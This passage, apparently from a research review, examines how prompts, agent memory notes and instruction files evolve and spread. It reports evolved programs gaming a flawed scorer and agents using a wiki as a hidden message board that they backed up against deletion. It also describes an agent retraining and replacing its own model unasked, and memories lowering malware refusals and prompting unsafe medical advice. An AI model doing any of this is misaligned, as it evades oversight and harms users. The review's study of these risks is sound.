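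With GPT-4.1 Mini, building on the parent prompt instead of starting again each time raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 points across the seven main tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the average gain was 22.2 points on five of those tasks. A model that started again each time still did worse when it received a summary of every failure. It averaged 78.9%, compared with 94.6% for a model that edited the parent and saw only four failures per round. Using the larger GPT-4.1 to write the prompts didn't help either, which is evidence against the idea that a capable model could find the same prompts in one step.

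The accumulation is visible in the prompts from one task, in which the model had to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories. The category names weren't in the starting prompt and appeared only in the feedback on wrong answers. When Yang and Zhan Shi added a sentence telling the model to copy such facts into the prompt, the inherited prompts ended up with 11.7 of the 12 names on average and scored 85.6%. The prompts written from the starting prompt scored 31.7% and had only four names in every run, because the model saw the same four failures each time.

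These tasks favour inheritance because most have rules that the model isn't told and can learn only from feedback. On two of the main tasks, which the model could already do well, inheritance changed the score by a point or less. On a translation task whose starting prompt already listed all the possible answers, it added 1.7 points. Editing the parent also changes what the model sees next, because solved questions drop off the list of failures. Part of the benefit may come from seeing new failures rather than from keeping the old text.

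The experiment also involved very little competition. Each search followed a single line of descent, and the model added what it had just read. This is accumulation by Lamarckian inheritance, which doesn't require a population.

### Independent sampling with an equal budget

Evolution looks less impressive in searches for programs, where the control has a full description of the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. As a control, they had the same model write 8,000 programs per task from the description alone.

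Studies usually let evolution and independent sampling generate the same number of programs, but this favours evolution. An evolutionary method shows the model the current program and part of the archive, so each new program used about six times as many tokens as an independent one. When both approaches had the same number of tokens, evolution's best program was at most 5% better in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28% better. That problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good solution keeps producing improvements on this problem, while on the others a fresh attempt is nearly as good.

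These leads are probably underestimates. When the comparison ran out of independent programs and had to stop, sampling had almost stopped improving, but evolution was still rising. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolves programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Evolution also kept improving there over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. Both methods got the same number of proposals but not a matched number of tokens, so prompting alone may have had less compute.

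The results for prompts and programs are compatible if inheritance helps mainly when a single attempt can't include everything a good solution needs. The bank task required facts from several rounds of feedback, and solutions to the Heilbronn problem improve through many small adjustments. When a model can almost solve a task from its description, few improvements are left to accumulate.

The same audit found that selection can spread a fault. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, but the scorer didn't check that a schedule included them all. A program that placed only three of them scored five times the baseline. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick, and more than a third of all candidates got the same score. Improvements accumulated in the sense that descendants kept what had scored well, but the population lost most of its variety to a program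 that left out nearly all the transactions. After Oved and colleagues removed such programs, evolution's lead on the task fell to between 2% and 4%.

Single runs are also a poor guide to which method is best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by the same team, compared three methods on a data-broadcasting task. One method ranked last when each was run once, but first when each was run forty times and judged by its best run.

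Fewer studies have followed the lineages. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) records every program with its parents, scores and prompts, so researchers can trace which lineages produced the major improvements. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that the best models work as "local refiners", whose offspring often beat their parents by staying close to them in meaning, while weaker models drifted away from what had worked. This is what we would expect if improvements accumulate, but a better understanding of the task might explain both the successful refinement and the high final scores. When the evaluator is noisy, offspring can also appear to beat their parents by chance.

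### Prompts that drift into nonsense

Improvements to a prompt last over generations only if they affect the score used for selection. In the few-shot version of Promptbreeder, Fernando and colleagues found that a unit's worked answers affected its score more than its task prompts did. After 1,600 mutations on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the two task prompts had become "The mutant" and "mutant". The unit still scored 87.1%, close to the 87.8% scored by prompts without worked answers.

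The word probably came from Promptbreeder's own template, which labels the place for a new prompt "INSTRUCTION MUTANT". Once the wording of a task prompt no longer affected the score, nothing removed stray text like this. In the terms of the Price equation, the selection term for the wording was close to zero, so only the model's habits and chance changed it. Irrelevant text even got into the worked answers, two of which included the controls of a video game about escaping from a building, followed by a correct sum about seashells. In another run, one of the prompts for translating English into German was a line of machine code.

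Some prompts also ended up repeating variations on one phrase. For the task of making sentences more formal, the first evolved prompt was empty and the second repeated variations on "I am the beginning of the end". This repetition resembles the loops that Fernando and colleagues saw when they fed a model only its own output, although the final prompt doesn't show how the repetition began.

### Removing words instead of rewriting them

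Odd text can be useful in a prompt. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) introduces PromptQuine, a method that improves prompts by deleting parts of them. It starts with identical copies of a prompt that contains one or more worked examples. To make a child, it copies a parent and deletes between one and four random tokens. It never adds, replaces or reorders tokens. The method scores the children on a small set of questions, keeps the better ones, and then re-ranks the best prompts on a larger set.

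In a pilot study with a simpler deletion method, a sentence about working step by step to be sure of the right answer became "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". Accuracy on MultiArith arithmetic problems rose from 81.5% to 86.7%. On six classification tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PromptQuine cut about half the tokens from a one-example prompt and raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 77.5%, compared with 75.8% for Promptbreeder and 73.6% for EvoPrompt. With four examples, pruning raised the average from 72.0% to 81.3%.

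Wang and colleagues also compared evolution with random deletion, using 1,000 different prompts for each. Random deletion rarely found a prompt that beat their simpler method, and its success rate relative to evolution approached zero as the prompts got longer. This is consistent with improvements accumulating over generations. Suppose a good version of a prompt needs ten particular tokens removed and ten others kept. If each token has a 50% chance of being deleted, all twenty come out right about once in a million tries, but a lineage can find useful deletions a few at a time and preserve them through exact copying.

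Exact copying probably matters a lot here. A language model given "sure we right answer" would likely restore the missing words, which would bring the score back down. PromptQuine can find these prompts because no model rewrites them between generations.

The search still got stuck easily. Different deletion orders led to different final prompts with different scores, and a standard genetic algorithm converged too early on one kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by letting only new offspring compete for places, so an early winner couldn't stay indefinitely. SePO's archive does the reverse, protecting old prompts from bad rewrites. The difference makes sense if deletion is less likely to lose a good idea than free rewriting is.

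The gains also depended on the starting layout. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, final accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% with small changes to labels and separators. The search can't repair a poor layout because it can only delete text. Removing the answer labels from the pruned examples usually lowered their scores, so pruning had kept some of the structure that affects the model's performance. But some pruned prompts worked well even with random words as labels, and Wang and colleagues can't explain why.

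### A language model that copies itself

PromptQuine takes its name from quines, programs that print their own code, but a separate program copies its prompts. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studies small language models that do produce their own copies. Each has a "genome", which is the text of a Python program, and reproduces in three steps:

1. Surrounding software runs the genome, which builds a new language model and trains it to reproduce the genome's own text.
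2. The software gives the trained model the phrase "Let there be life!" and samples its reply.
3. The reply is the genome of the next generation, and any sampling errors in it are mutations.

The surrounding software provides the computing power and does the sampling, but it never edits a genome or chooses what a child will be. The genome controls the model's size and training, which affect how well the model memorises its text and therefore how accurately it copies that text. Text can therefore evolve to copy itself more accurately.

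In the copying test, Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each model. The number of exact copies was 14, 15 and 14. All the others had fatal errors, since nearly any change to the code breaks it. To test whether harmless mutations are inherited, Hintze added comments, which Python ignores. One child had "evs." in place of "ever". All 20 of its offspring had the same change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those. A model is unlikely to write "evs." by habit, so the offspring inherited the change rather than reconstructing it.

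The selection experiment started with a deliberately poor copier, which made an exact copy of itself only 5.5% of the time. Each of the 100 members of the population had the same computing budget and split it between training and producing offspring. Producing offspring was the only measure of success. After 16 generations, average copying accuracy had reached 92%.

Two mutations explain the rise. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines that adjusted the model's settings. The ancestor had made 2 exact copies in 24 attempts. The first mutation enlarged the model slightly, and its carrier made 12 exact copies in 21 attempts. One generation later, a descendant of that carrier acquired the second mutation, which raised the learning rate, and made 21 in 25. All 88 working members of the final generation had inherited both changes. Experiments on prompts rarely document accumulation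 this clearly, but this is only two steps in one population, and the ancestor had obvious room for improvement.

Text that didn't affect survival decayed, much as Promptbreeder's task prompts did. One lineage carried a short story in its comments, and within 300 steps the story lost its title and about 40% of its length. Another carried 100 facts, and 26 of them mutated. A third carried a table of moves for a simple game, but here Hintze selected on the game score. The table started about as good as a random one and reached perfect play in 107 steps, about as fast as the same search with ordinary random mutation.

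The selection criterion could also end the process. In an earlier version, Hintze favored parents that used less training. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation, and the population died out in the next because the mutant's offspring couldn't copy themselves.

Perfect copying also stops evolution. In another version, the models passed on their weights directly, and the text they wrote included the line of code that mutated those weights. Twelve populations independently turned that line into a comment, after which their members produced no broken offspring but also no new variants. Something similar could happen in Promptbreeder if a mutation prompt came to mean "repeat this instruction unchanged". Selection might favour such a prompt because it would protect a good task prompt from harmful rewriting, but the other mutation operators would still change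 the task prompt.

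## How do agents' instructions reach later agents, and who checks them?

Persistent instructions are text that an agent saves in one session for itself or other agents to read in later ones. Unlike the prompts in an optimiser, this text usually has no score. It lasts until somebody deletes it, and it spreads when a person or an agent copies it.

### Six routes from one session to the next

An agent that discovers something useful loses it at the end of the session unless it writes it down. Six kinds of text can carry it further:

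| Text | Who writes it | Who reads it | What keeps or copies it | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | People, a prompt optimiser or the agent itself | The agent, in every later session | A test score or the operator's decision | Usually before release, but an automatic loop can skip this |
| Memory notes | The agent, during or after a task | The same agent, or others that share its memory | The agent's own choice of what to save | Seldom note by note |
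| Skill file | People and agents | Agents that select the skill for a task | Developers and agents who copy the folder | Only if the project reviews its changes |
| Instruction file in a code repository | People and agents | Every agent that works on the project | It stays until somebody deletes it | Only if the project reviews its changes |
| Brief for a subagent | An agent that delegates part of its task | The subagent | Normally nothing, unless an agent saves it or passes it on | Almost never |
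| Shared or public page | Anybody who can edit the page | Any agent that finds it | The site's moderators, and agents that repost it | Sometimes, after publication |

A repository is a project's folder of code and a history of every saved change. Coding agents such as Claude Code automatically load its instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in every session. A skill file describes how to do one kind of job. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent normally sees only a skill's name and description until it decides it needs the rest.

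Text can also move from one route to another. For example, an agent may use its memory notes to draft changes to a team's instruction file, and the team may review every change but never look at the notes.

### One instruction over four sessions

In this invented example, an instruction passes through four sessions, each with a different agent:

1. An agent corrects a typo in the template for a company's invoices. Running all the project's tests takes 40 minutes, so it saves a memory note: "For changes to the invoice template, run only the invoice tests. The full set takes 40 minutes, and the template doesn't affect the rest."
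2. A second agent tidies the notes and moves the useful ones to the project's instruction file. It shortens this one to "Run only the tests for the files you changed."
3. A third agent sets up a new project for card payments and copies the instruction file from the invoice project. In the new project, all the tests together take two minutes, and a change to one file often breaks another.
4. A fourth agent changes how the payments project rounds amounts. It treats the copied line as policy, runs the tests for one file, and reports that the change has passed all required tests. The refund code relied on the old rounding and no longer works.

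The original note was correct. The second agent's version would suit many projects, but it leaves out the condition that made the note true and the reason that would help a reader notice when the note no longer applies. The third agent copied the whole file, so it may never have considered the line separately. A mutation prompt in Promptbreeder is passed on in a similar way, together with the task prompts in its unit.

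Nobody chose the final behaviour, and reviewers would have struggled to spot it. The second agent's edit was a short, sensible sentence, and the third agent's work was a new file, with no earlier version in that project to compare it with.

### Itemised notes and sudden collapse

The second agent could lose the reason because it rewrote the note. *Agentic Context Engineering* describes a system, ACE, that avoids most such rewriting. It divides the work among three roles, and in the main experiments the same model plays all of them:

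- The generator attempts a task with the help of the current notes and marks which notes were useful or misleading.
- The reflector studies the attempt and its result, and extracts lessons from them.
- The curator turns the lessons into a few short entries.

An ordinary program then adds these entries to the notes, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or did harm. The program removes entries that mean nearly the same as others. Because no model rewrites the whole collection, old entries normally keep their wording.

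The developers chose this design after testing an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld. In that method, a model rewrites all the notes at every step. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved by an agent without notes. The developers call this context collapse.

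That result comes from one run, but an ablation supports it. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, the agent averaged 53.3% without notes, 56.9% with a version of ACE that lacked itemised updates, and 70.3% with the full system. So 13.4 of the 17 points gained depended on adding entries instead of rewriting all the notes.

These results show that a model's copying, which heredity depends on, can be unreliable in a way that an average error rate doesn't capture. If each rewrite lost 1% of the notes, about 55% of the original notes would remain after 60 rewrites, and the decline would be easy to see. In the Dynamic Cheatsheet run, more than 99% of the text disappeared in a single step after a long period of growth. Measuring fidelity only during the first 60 steps would have given little warning.

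A model may not be able to restore what a rewrite has removed. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write instruction files and compared them with developers' files for the same projects. The generated files preserved the developers' full intent in 19.4% of 278 sections and part of it in 61.2%, and the remaining sections were missing. A current model would probably do better, but some project rules can't be worked out from the code.

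Across all of AppWorld's test tasks, ACE raised the average score of an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. With ACE, the score still reached 57.2% when the reflector didn't have the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code ran. Without such feedback, the notes could lower accuracy. When ACE labelled terms in financial reports and updated its notes as it went, with no correct answers to learn from, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

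Faithful copying preserves bad notes as well as good ones. To test the effect of bad notes, the developers replaced the reflector at some steps with one instructed to produce harmful lessons. On the same financial task, but with correct answers available, ACE scored 78.3% with no sabotage, 76.1% with sabotage at every fifth step, and 66.7% with sabotage at every step. The system is thus fairly robust, but a supervisor who watched only the score could easily miss that a fifth of the lessons came from the harmful reflector.

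### How much of this text do agents write?

Instruction files are now common, especially in well-known projects. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred repositories. The median project had 818 words of instructions, which a person can read in about four minutes.

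Agents write a substantial part of this text. Coding tools often add a marker to a commit (a saved change), and Zarzycki found such markers on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that changed these instruction files. Wang and colleagues found the signature of an agent or bot on 37.6% of revisions to skill files, about the same share as for other changes in the same repositories. The exact amount is unknown because some agents leave no marker, and a marked commit may contain text that a person dictated.

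Some projects make it harder to trace where a change came from. Zarzycki found that 7.5% of projects with rules for commit messages prohibit crediting an AI, roughly twice the share that require it.

About half of the projects also have rules about editing the instruction files. A rule such as "Add anything you learn about this project to this file" affects how later agents change the file it appears in. These rules are self-referential, like Promptbreeder's, but there is no tournament to remove the ones that lead to bad edits.

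Like the second agent's version in the example, 74% of instructions give no reason. Only about one project in nine cites an incident or other evidence for any of its rules. These figures are approximate because language models classified the instructions, and Zarzycki warns that the models agreed with one another much more closely than with a human reviewer.

### Copies that nobody tracks

People spread skill files mainly by copying folders. In the dataset described in *GitSkills* (2026), 50.5% of the files are exact copies of another file. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counted more than two million listings on one marketplace, SkillsMP, four times as many as six months earlier. Skills there have no version numbers, and the marketplace doesn't record which ones derive from others. If an author fixes a dangerous instruction, people who copied the old version don't automatically receive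 the correction.

*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dated history of each file to reconstruct who copied from whom, across about 2.2 million cases of a repository adopting a skill. Nearly two-thirds of the repositories shared no skill with any other, so the copying is concentrated in the rest. Many people and agents decide separately what to copy, which makes the process closer to Müller and colleagues' ecosystem than to their breeder.

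Copies can also diverge within one project. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from instruction files meant for different coding tools, and 16.1% gave conflicting or otherwise divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-history app, one file had agents check code formatting with Prettier, and the other required a different program, Biome.

Public pages can carry text even further. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. According to Willison's timeline, the agents made backup copies when a moderator began deleting pages.

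The wiki case clearly shows communication, and the backups show that text could outlast the page it first appeared on. But the case doesn't establish inheritance, because agents built on the same model and given similar tasks might have found the same tricks independently. To establish it, a study would have to show that agents that read a particular page behaved more like its writers than agents that hadn't read it, and then passed on their own version.

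### Do saved instructions work?

A saved instruction can change how an agent behaves. Wang and colleagues took rules that developers had added to real skill files, such as a command to run, and wrote requests for which each rule mattered. They gave models the file from either before or after the rule was added. Across 16 open models, the new version raised the share of answers that followed the rule by 41 percentage points. With the new version, four agents that could run commands took the required action more often, by 16 to 36 percentage points.

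Older and newer models responded about equally, so an instruction can still work after the model that wrote it is replaced. It can also affect work it wasn't meant for. When a request didn't call for the new rule, six models still used its command or file name 2 to 6 points more often than before.

Agents can follow more rules without completing more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no effect of instruction files on success for two coding agents. Most failures came from difficulty in writing the code, and information about the project would not have prevented them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that files written by developers gave results 7% better on average than files written by models, and advises against using the model-written ones for now.

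These findings are consistent with each other if most test tasks don't depend on the rules in the file. They also mean that an instruction can change how an agent works with little effect on its test score. For example, the instruction "Run only the tests for the files you changed" could go unnoticed in a benchmark that counts only finished tasks.

How well a skill works depends a lot on whether it is tested before an agent relies on it. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents that wrote their own skills had pass rates 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, whereas skills selected by people raised the same agents' pass rates by 18 to 25 points. In *Skill∞* (2026), an automatic method that repeatedly improves its skills reached 60.7% on the same benchmark, compared with 56.4% for human-selected skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills that an agent simply wrote for itself.

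Agents can write good persistent instructions, but their first drafts are often worse than no instructions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes systems that keep a revised skill only if it improves results on tasks set aside for testing. An agent that saves a note while working normally has no such test.

Good skills also help less when agents have to find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) let agents choose which skills to use and added distracting ones from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, even though the good skills were still available.

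### Who reviews the changes?

On GitHub, a developer or agent can submit a change as a pull request, which lets others comment before it becomes part of the project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files or skills. An AI wrote or helped write about a third of them. In 71.9% of the pull requests, no reviewer raised a real concern about the instructions; either nobody commented on them, or the comments only approved or summarised the change.

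In 69% of cases, the pull request containing the instructions also changed other files, typically code. In 949 pull requests, reviewers discussed other parts of the change but not the instructions.

The true rate of review is probably even lower, because the sample includes only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, even if only an automatic message. It also excludes changes that developers and agents save without a pull request. However, a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read the text, since a reviewer may read a good instruction and not comment.

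Yang and colleagues gave three AI reviewers the full repositories and found that they raised few of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The best raised 3.9%, the worst 1.3%, and all three together 6.9%. None found any of the 38 references to files or practices that didn't exist. On one project, a reviewer praised the folder structure in an instruction file that referred to a nonexistent folder.

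This test is strict, because a reviewer gets no credit for a valid concern that no person had raised. It used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and newer models may do better. But one cause of failure may persist in more capable models. The reviewing agent loads the project's instruction file as part of its own instructions, including the changes it is supposed to judge, and in several cases it obeyed those changes. For example, a reviewer that loads "Run only the tests for the files you changed" might follow the line instead of asking whether it belongs there. Loading the old instructions and presenting the new ones only as text to examine would remove this problem.

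When people do review AI-written instructions, they catch problems that AI reviewers miss. In 78% of the 139 pull requests with such instructions where both commented, a person raised a concern that the AI had missed. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers in the later test missed. That percentage is somewhat inflated because the researchers used an author's response as one sign that a concern was valid.

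### Reading, comparing and rolling back

Text is easy to read, compare and restore. Version history shows which lines changed, when, and from which account. If a bad line gets in, a developer can restore the previous version in seconds, and the next session will start without it.

When Wang and colleagues gave eight models a skill file from which a developer had deleted a rule, the models followed that rule 27 to 33 points less often. The drop was only about 12 points when the developer had deleted a duplicate, presumably because the other copy remained. This comparison rests on only 27 cases, but it shows the main weakness of rollback, which is that it leaves other copies of an instruction in place. Deleting the line about tests from the invoice project wouldn't remove the copy in the payments project, nor would it repair the refund code.

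Version history covers only what is under version control. Most instruction files and many skills are in repositories, but a subagent's brief may exist only in a log, and a memory system may overwrite its notes. ACE's entries are numbered, so they can be deleted selectively, and the paper suggests doing this to remove outdated or incorrect information. It doesn't test how completely deleting an entry removes that information once other entries have built on it.

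The number of notes is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a company runs 200 agent sessions a day and each saves two notes. Reading every note for 30 seconds would take three hours and 20 minutes a day, not counting the time needed to check whether the notes are true. Even a careful reader may not foresee a note's effect, as with Promptbreeder's "SOLUTION".

Old instructions also accumulate. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number in a file more than triples over its lifetime. One reason is that lines are hard to delete safely. Two instructions may cover the same need, so removing either one is harmless but removing both is not. With 39 instructions, the median at the end of the study, there are 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations to test. Knowing why somebody added a line makes most of that testing unnecessary.

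Chakrabarti describes the chance that somebody deletes an instruction of age a as

h(a) ≈ e^(−ba) × s(a),

where age is counted in commits, e^(−ba) is the chance that the maintainer can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. The data suggest that b is about 0.22, which means that the chance of recovering the reason halves roughly every three commits. Under this model, about three-quarters of instructions would never be deleted individually. In practice, most disappear when somebody rewrites the file wholesale, and the file then starts growing again. The pattern in real repositories fits forgotten reasons better than the other explanations Chakrabarti tested, but it can't prove the cause.

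One experiment supports keeping the reason beside the instruction. Models maintained prompts for 51 rounds, either with or without comments explaining why each instruction was there. The model that carried out the task never saw the comments. Prompts without comments ended up about three times as long as the reference instructions, while those with comments stayed close to the reference length and worked equally well. In a shorter test, comments taken from unrelated tasks also kept prompts short, so length alone doesn't show that the maintainers used the reasons. Still, recording a reason takes little effort. In the invented example, the third agent would have learned from it that the advice came from a project with a 40-minute test run.

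If each copied line carried the name of its source project and the date, a correction could reach every project that used it. Exact copies are easy to match to their source, but rewriting hides where a line came from. *SkillTrace* (2026) looks for smaller traces of a skill's origin that may survive even when the full text no longer resembles the source.

Requiring a person's approval for every note would use up most of the time that the agents save. A team could instead let ordinary notes expire and require approval only before an agent makes one permanent, applies it more widely or copies it to another project. In the example, a person would then have reviewed the line in the second and third sessions, when its meaning changed and it spread. The studies of review show that people find real faults in instructions, but the studies don't compare projects that require such approval with similar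 projects that don't.

People were already pruning machines' rules in the 1980s. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from that decade that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand, which was feasible for one program with one attentive user.

With millions of copied skills, reviewers have to choose which to read, and popularity is a poor guide. Seddik estimates that checking the 100 most-starred repositories would prevent only 0.5% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, while checking the 100 ranked highest by a model of past copying would prevent 14.9%. Even with the model's ranking, about 85% of those adoptions would still happen.

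## Can inherited instructions change behaviour nobody meant to change?

An agent's saved notes can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent that improves itself also changes in unintended ways, with undesirable or harmful results. Their memory experiments are the most relevant here because the model's weights stay fixed and only the text it reads changes.

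### A coding agent that stopped refusing

SE-Agent is a coding agent that sums up its past work as strategies and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 real programming problems, using a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%.

They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious programs. It refused 159 (99.4%) without the notes and 87 (54.4%) with them, far too large a drop to be chance. The share of requests that led to a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the requests made with the notes produced code that counted as neither a refusal nor a successful attack. The notes came from fixing bugs, and nobody had rewarded the agent for writing malware.

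The cause of the drop is less clear. The prompt with the notes was longer and also encouraged the model to learn from earlier successes. The experiment had no control with equally long notes on another subject, or with ordinary coding advice that no agent had refined. The wording around a request may matter by itself. In two other experiments in the same paper, Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3% and 46.3% of the same malware requests before any evolution, probably because the surrounding instructions differed. Adding a memory of past coding tasks then lowered the 46.3% refusal rate to 11.9%.

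### Ratings that favour the wrong action

Shao and colleagues also tested whether records of customer ratings could mislead an agent. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received three successful and three failed past interactions, then a new request. The published examples also give a success rate for each possible action and define success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100.

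In one medical case, the records listed a 1% success rate for emergency-room referrals, because patients had complained about false alarms, and a 99% success rate for reassurance. When a user then wrote that they had been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and deep breathing, citing the two success rates. In a customer-service case, the model responded to a question about the exchange policy by refunding the customer's latest order.

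Without records, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. With records, the automatic judge's count of unsafe responses ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judges disagreed with it on at most two cases per model. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 23 unsafe responses, but it sent a gunshot victim to the emergency room. It reasoned that the low ratings seemed to come from patients who hadn't had a real emergency, and so inferred the condition missing from the records.

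These cases are good evidence that misleading records can override a model's judgement. They don't show that an agent would collect such records by itself, because the researchers wrote the records, and the ratings are probably much more lopsided than a real clinic's would be.

### From one refund to a rule

In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent started with an empty memory and built up its own records as it handled 100 requests from simulated customers. Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and the customers. After each reply, the customer gave a rating, which went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues tested the agent on ten queries.

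The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, sometime after round 50 it had refunded a customer who had made an unreasonable request, and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings.

With invented numbers, one refund could have such a lasting effect as follows:

1. The score rewards one thing. The company wants to solve problems at a reasonable cost, but the memory stores only the customers' ratings.
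2. The agent grants an unreasonable refund, gets a high rating, and records "Refund: 1 success in 1 attempt." The record leaves out why this customer was pleased, so it reads as a lesson about all customers. The agent has also explained the company's policy three times, with one success.
3. Later sessions treat the record as an instruction. Given a choice between 100% and 33%, the agent refunds.
4. The results seem to confirm the lesson. If 19 of the next 20 refunds get high ratings, the success rate for refunds is 20 out of 21, or 95%. Explaining the policy stays at 33%, even if it would satisfy 70% of customers, because the agent no longer tries it.

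More experience can't correct this rule, because the memory never records the cost of the refunds. Shao and colleagues point out a further bias in medicine, where the patients most harmed by false reassurance often have no chance to leave a rating.

The simulation is weaker evidence than the 40 written cases. Each point on its curve is based on ten queries, so one query changes the rate by ten percentage points. The paper also leaves unclear what the simulated customers rewarded, because the rater's instructions it prints are for a sales scenario and tell the rater to give high ratings only to a salesperson who lies about a drone.

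### The same test on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the ratings test on 11 newer models. Shao is one of the co-authors, so this is a follow-up by an overlapping team and not an independent replication. Version 1.5 of the report, from February, gives the rate of unsafe responses for each model. Averaged over the 11 models, the rates were:

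| Domain | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |
| Average | 12.5% | 66.4% | 53.2% |

With memory, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any domain, with or without memory, so a model can read biased records without following them. In sales, nearly half of the responses were unsafe even without memory, so only the increase with memory can be due to the records.

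As in the earlier test, the researchers supplied the experiences in each case, so the new results confirm that bad records affect many current models but don't show that agents tend to produce such records.

### What the fixes achieved

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix. They told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide independently. On the malware requests, SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering only 12.5 of the 45 points it had lost, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. Its coding score didn't change. In the 40 written cases, the warning reduced unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

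A warning helped less with the newer models, as the last column of the table shows. Results also varied widely around the averages. With the warning, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. Two models did worse in sales with the warning, though only by two cases out of ten each. One likely reason for the limited effect is that the prompt still contains the lopsided success rates and still defines success as a high rating.

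Besides the problems with memory, Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on tasks they had set themselves, even when the training material included nothing harmful. When agents made tools and later reused them, 65.5% of the test cases ended unsafely. Agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in outside projects. The best model refused to use 7.3% of these projects, but 69.0% when it was told to check for danger.

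AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to combine several model calls, raised coding accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3% but lowered refusals of malware requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. Its final workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and picked one. In the published example, it picked the most complete piece of malware. Adding a safety reminder to the selection step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

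An agent can also change its own weights without being asked. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent given a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model it ran on.

### Do prompt optimisers lose what the score ignores?

SE-Agent got better at its task but worse at refusing, which nobody was measuring. If optimised prompts have the same problem, a rising test score would be a poor reason to trust them. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* directly tested whether they do, with hypotheses and measures fixed in advance.

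GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad each optimised a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the score counted only correct answers. The starting prompt also had four requirements that earned no points:

- to output a single JSON object, a format that other software can read, and nothing else;
- to cite only articles that were in the input;
- to say so when the input didn't contain the answer;
- to keep the answer to 20 words.

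On HotpotQA, correct answers rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, depending on the optimiser, while the share of responses that broke the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 points. Nearly all of the new violations came from responses being cut off, rather than from the feared side effect. The optimised prompts led the model to reason before answering, and it often hit the 200-token limit before it reached the answer. A missing answer counted as a violation of the other rules too.

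When the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every response included an answer, and the responses followed the rules on citations, missing information and length about as well as before. The one remaining violation was reasoning placed before the JSON object, which appeared in between 26% and 62% of responses, compared with 3% for the starting prompt. A program that expects only JSON would fail on every response with this extra text.

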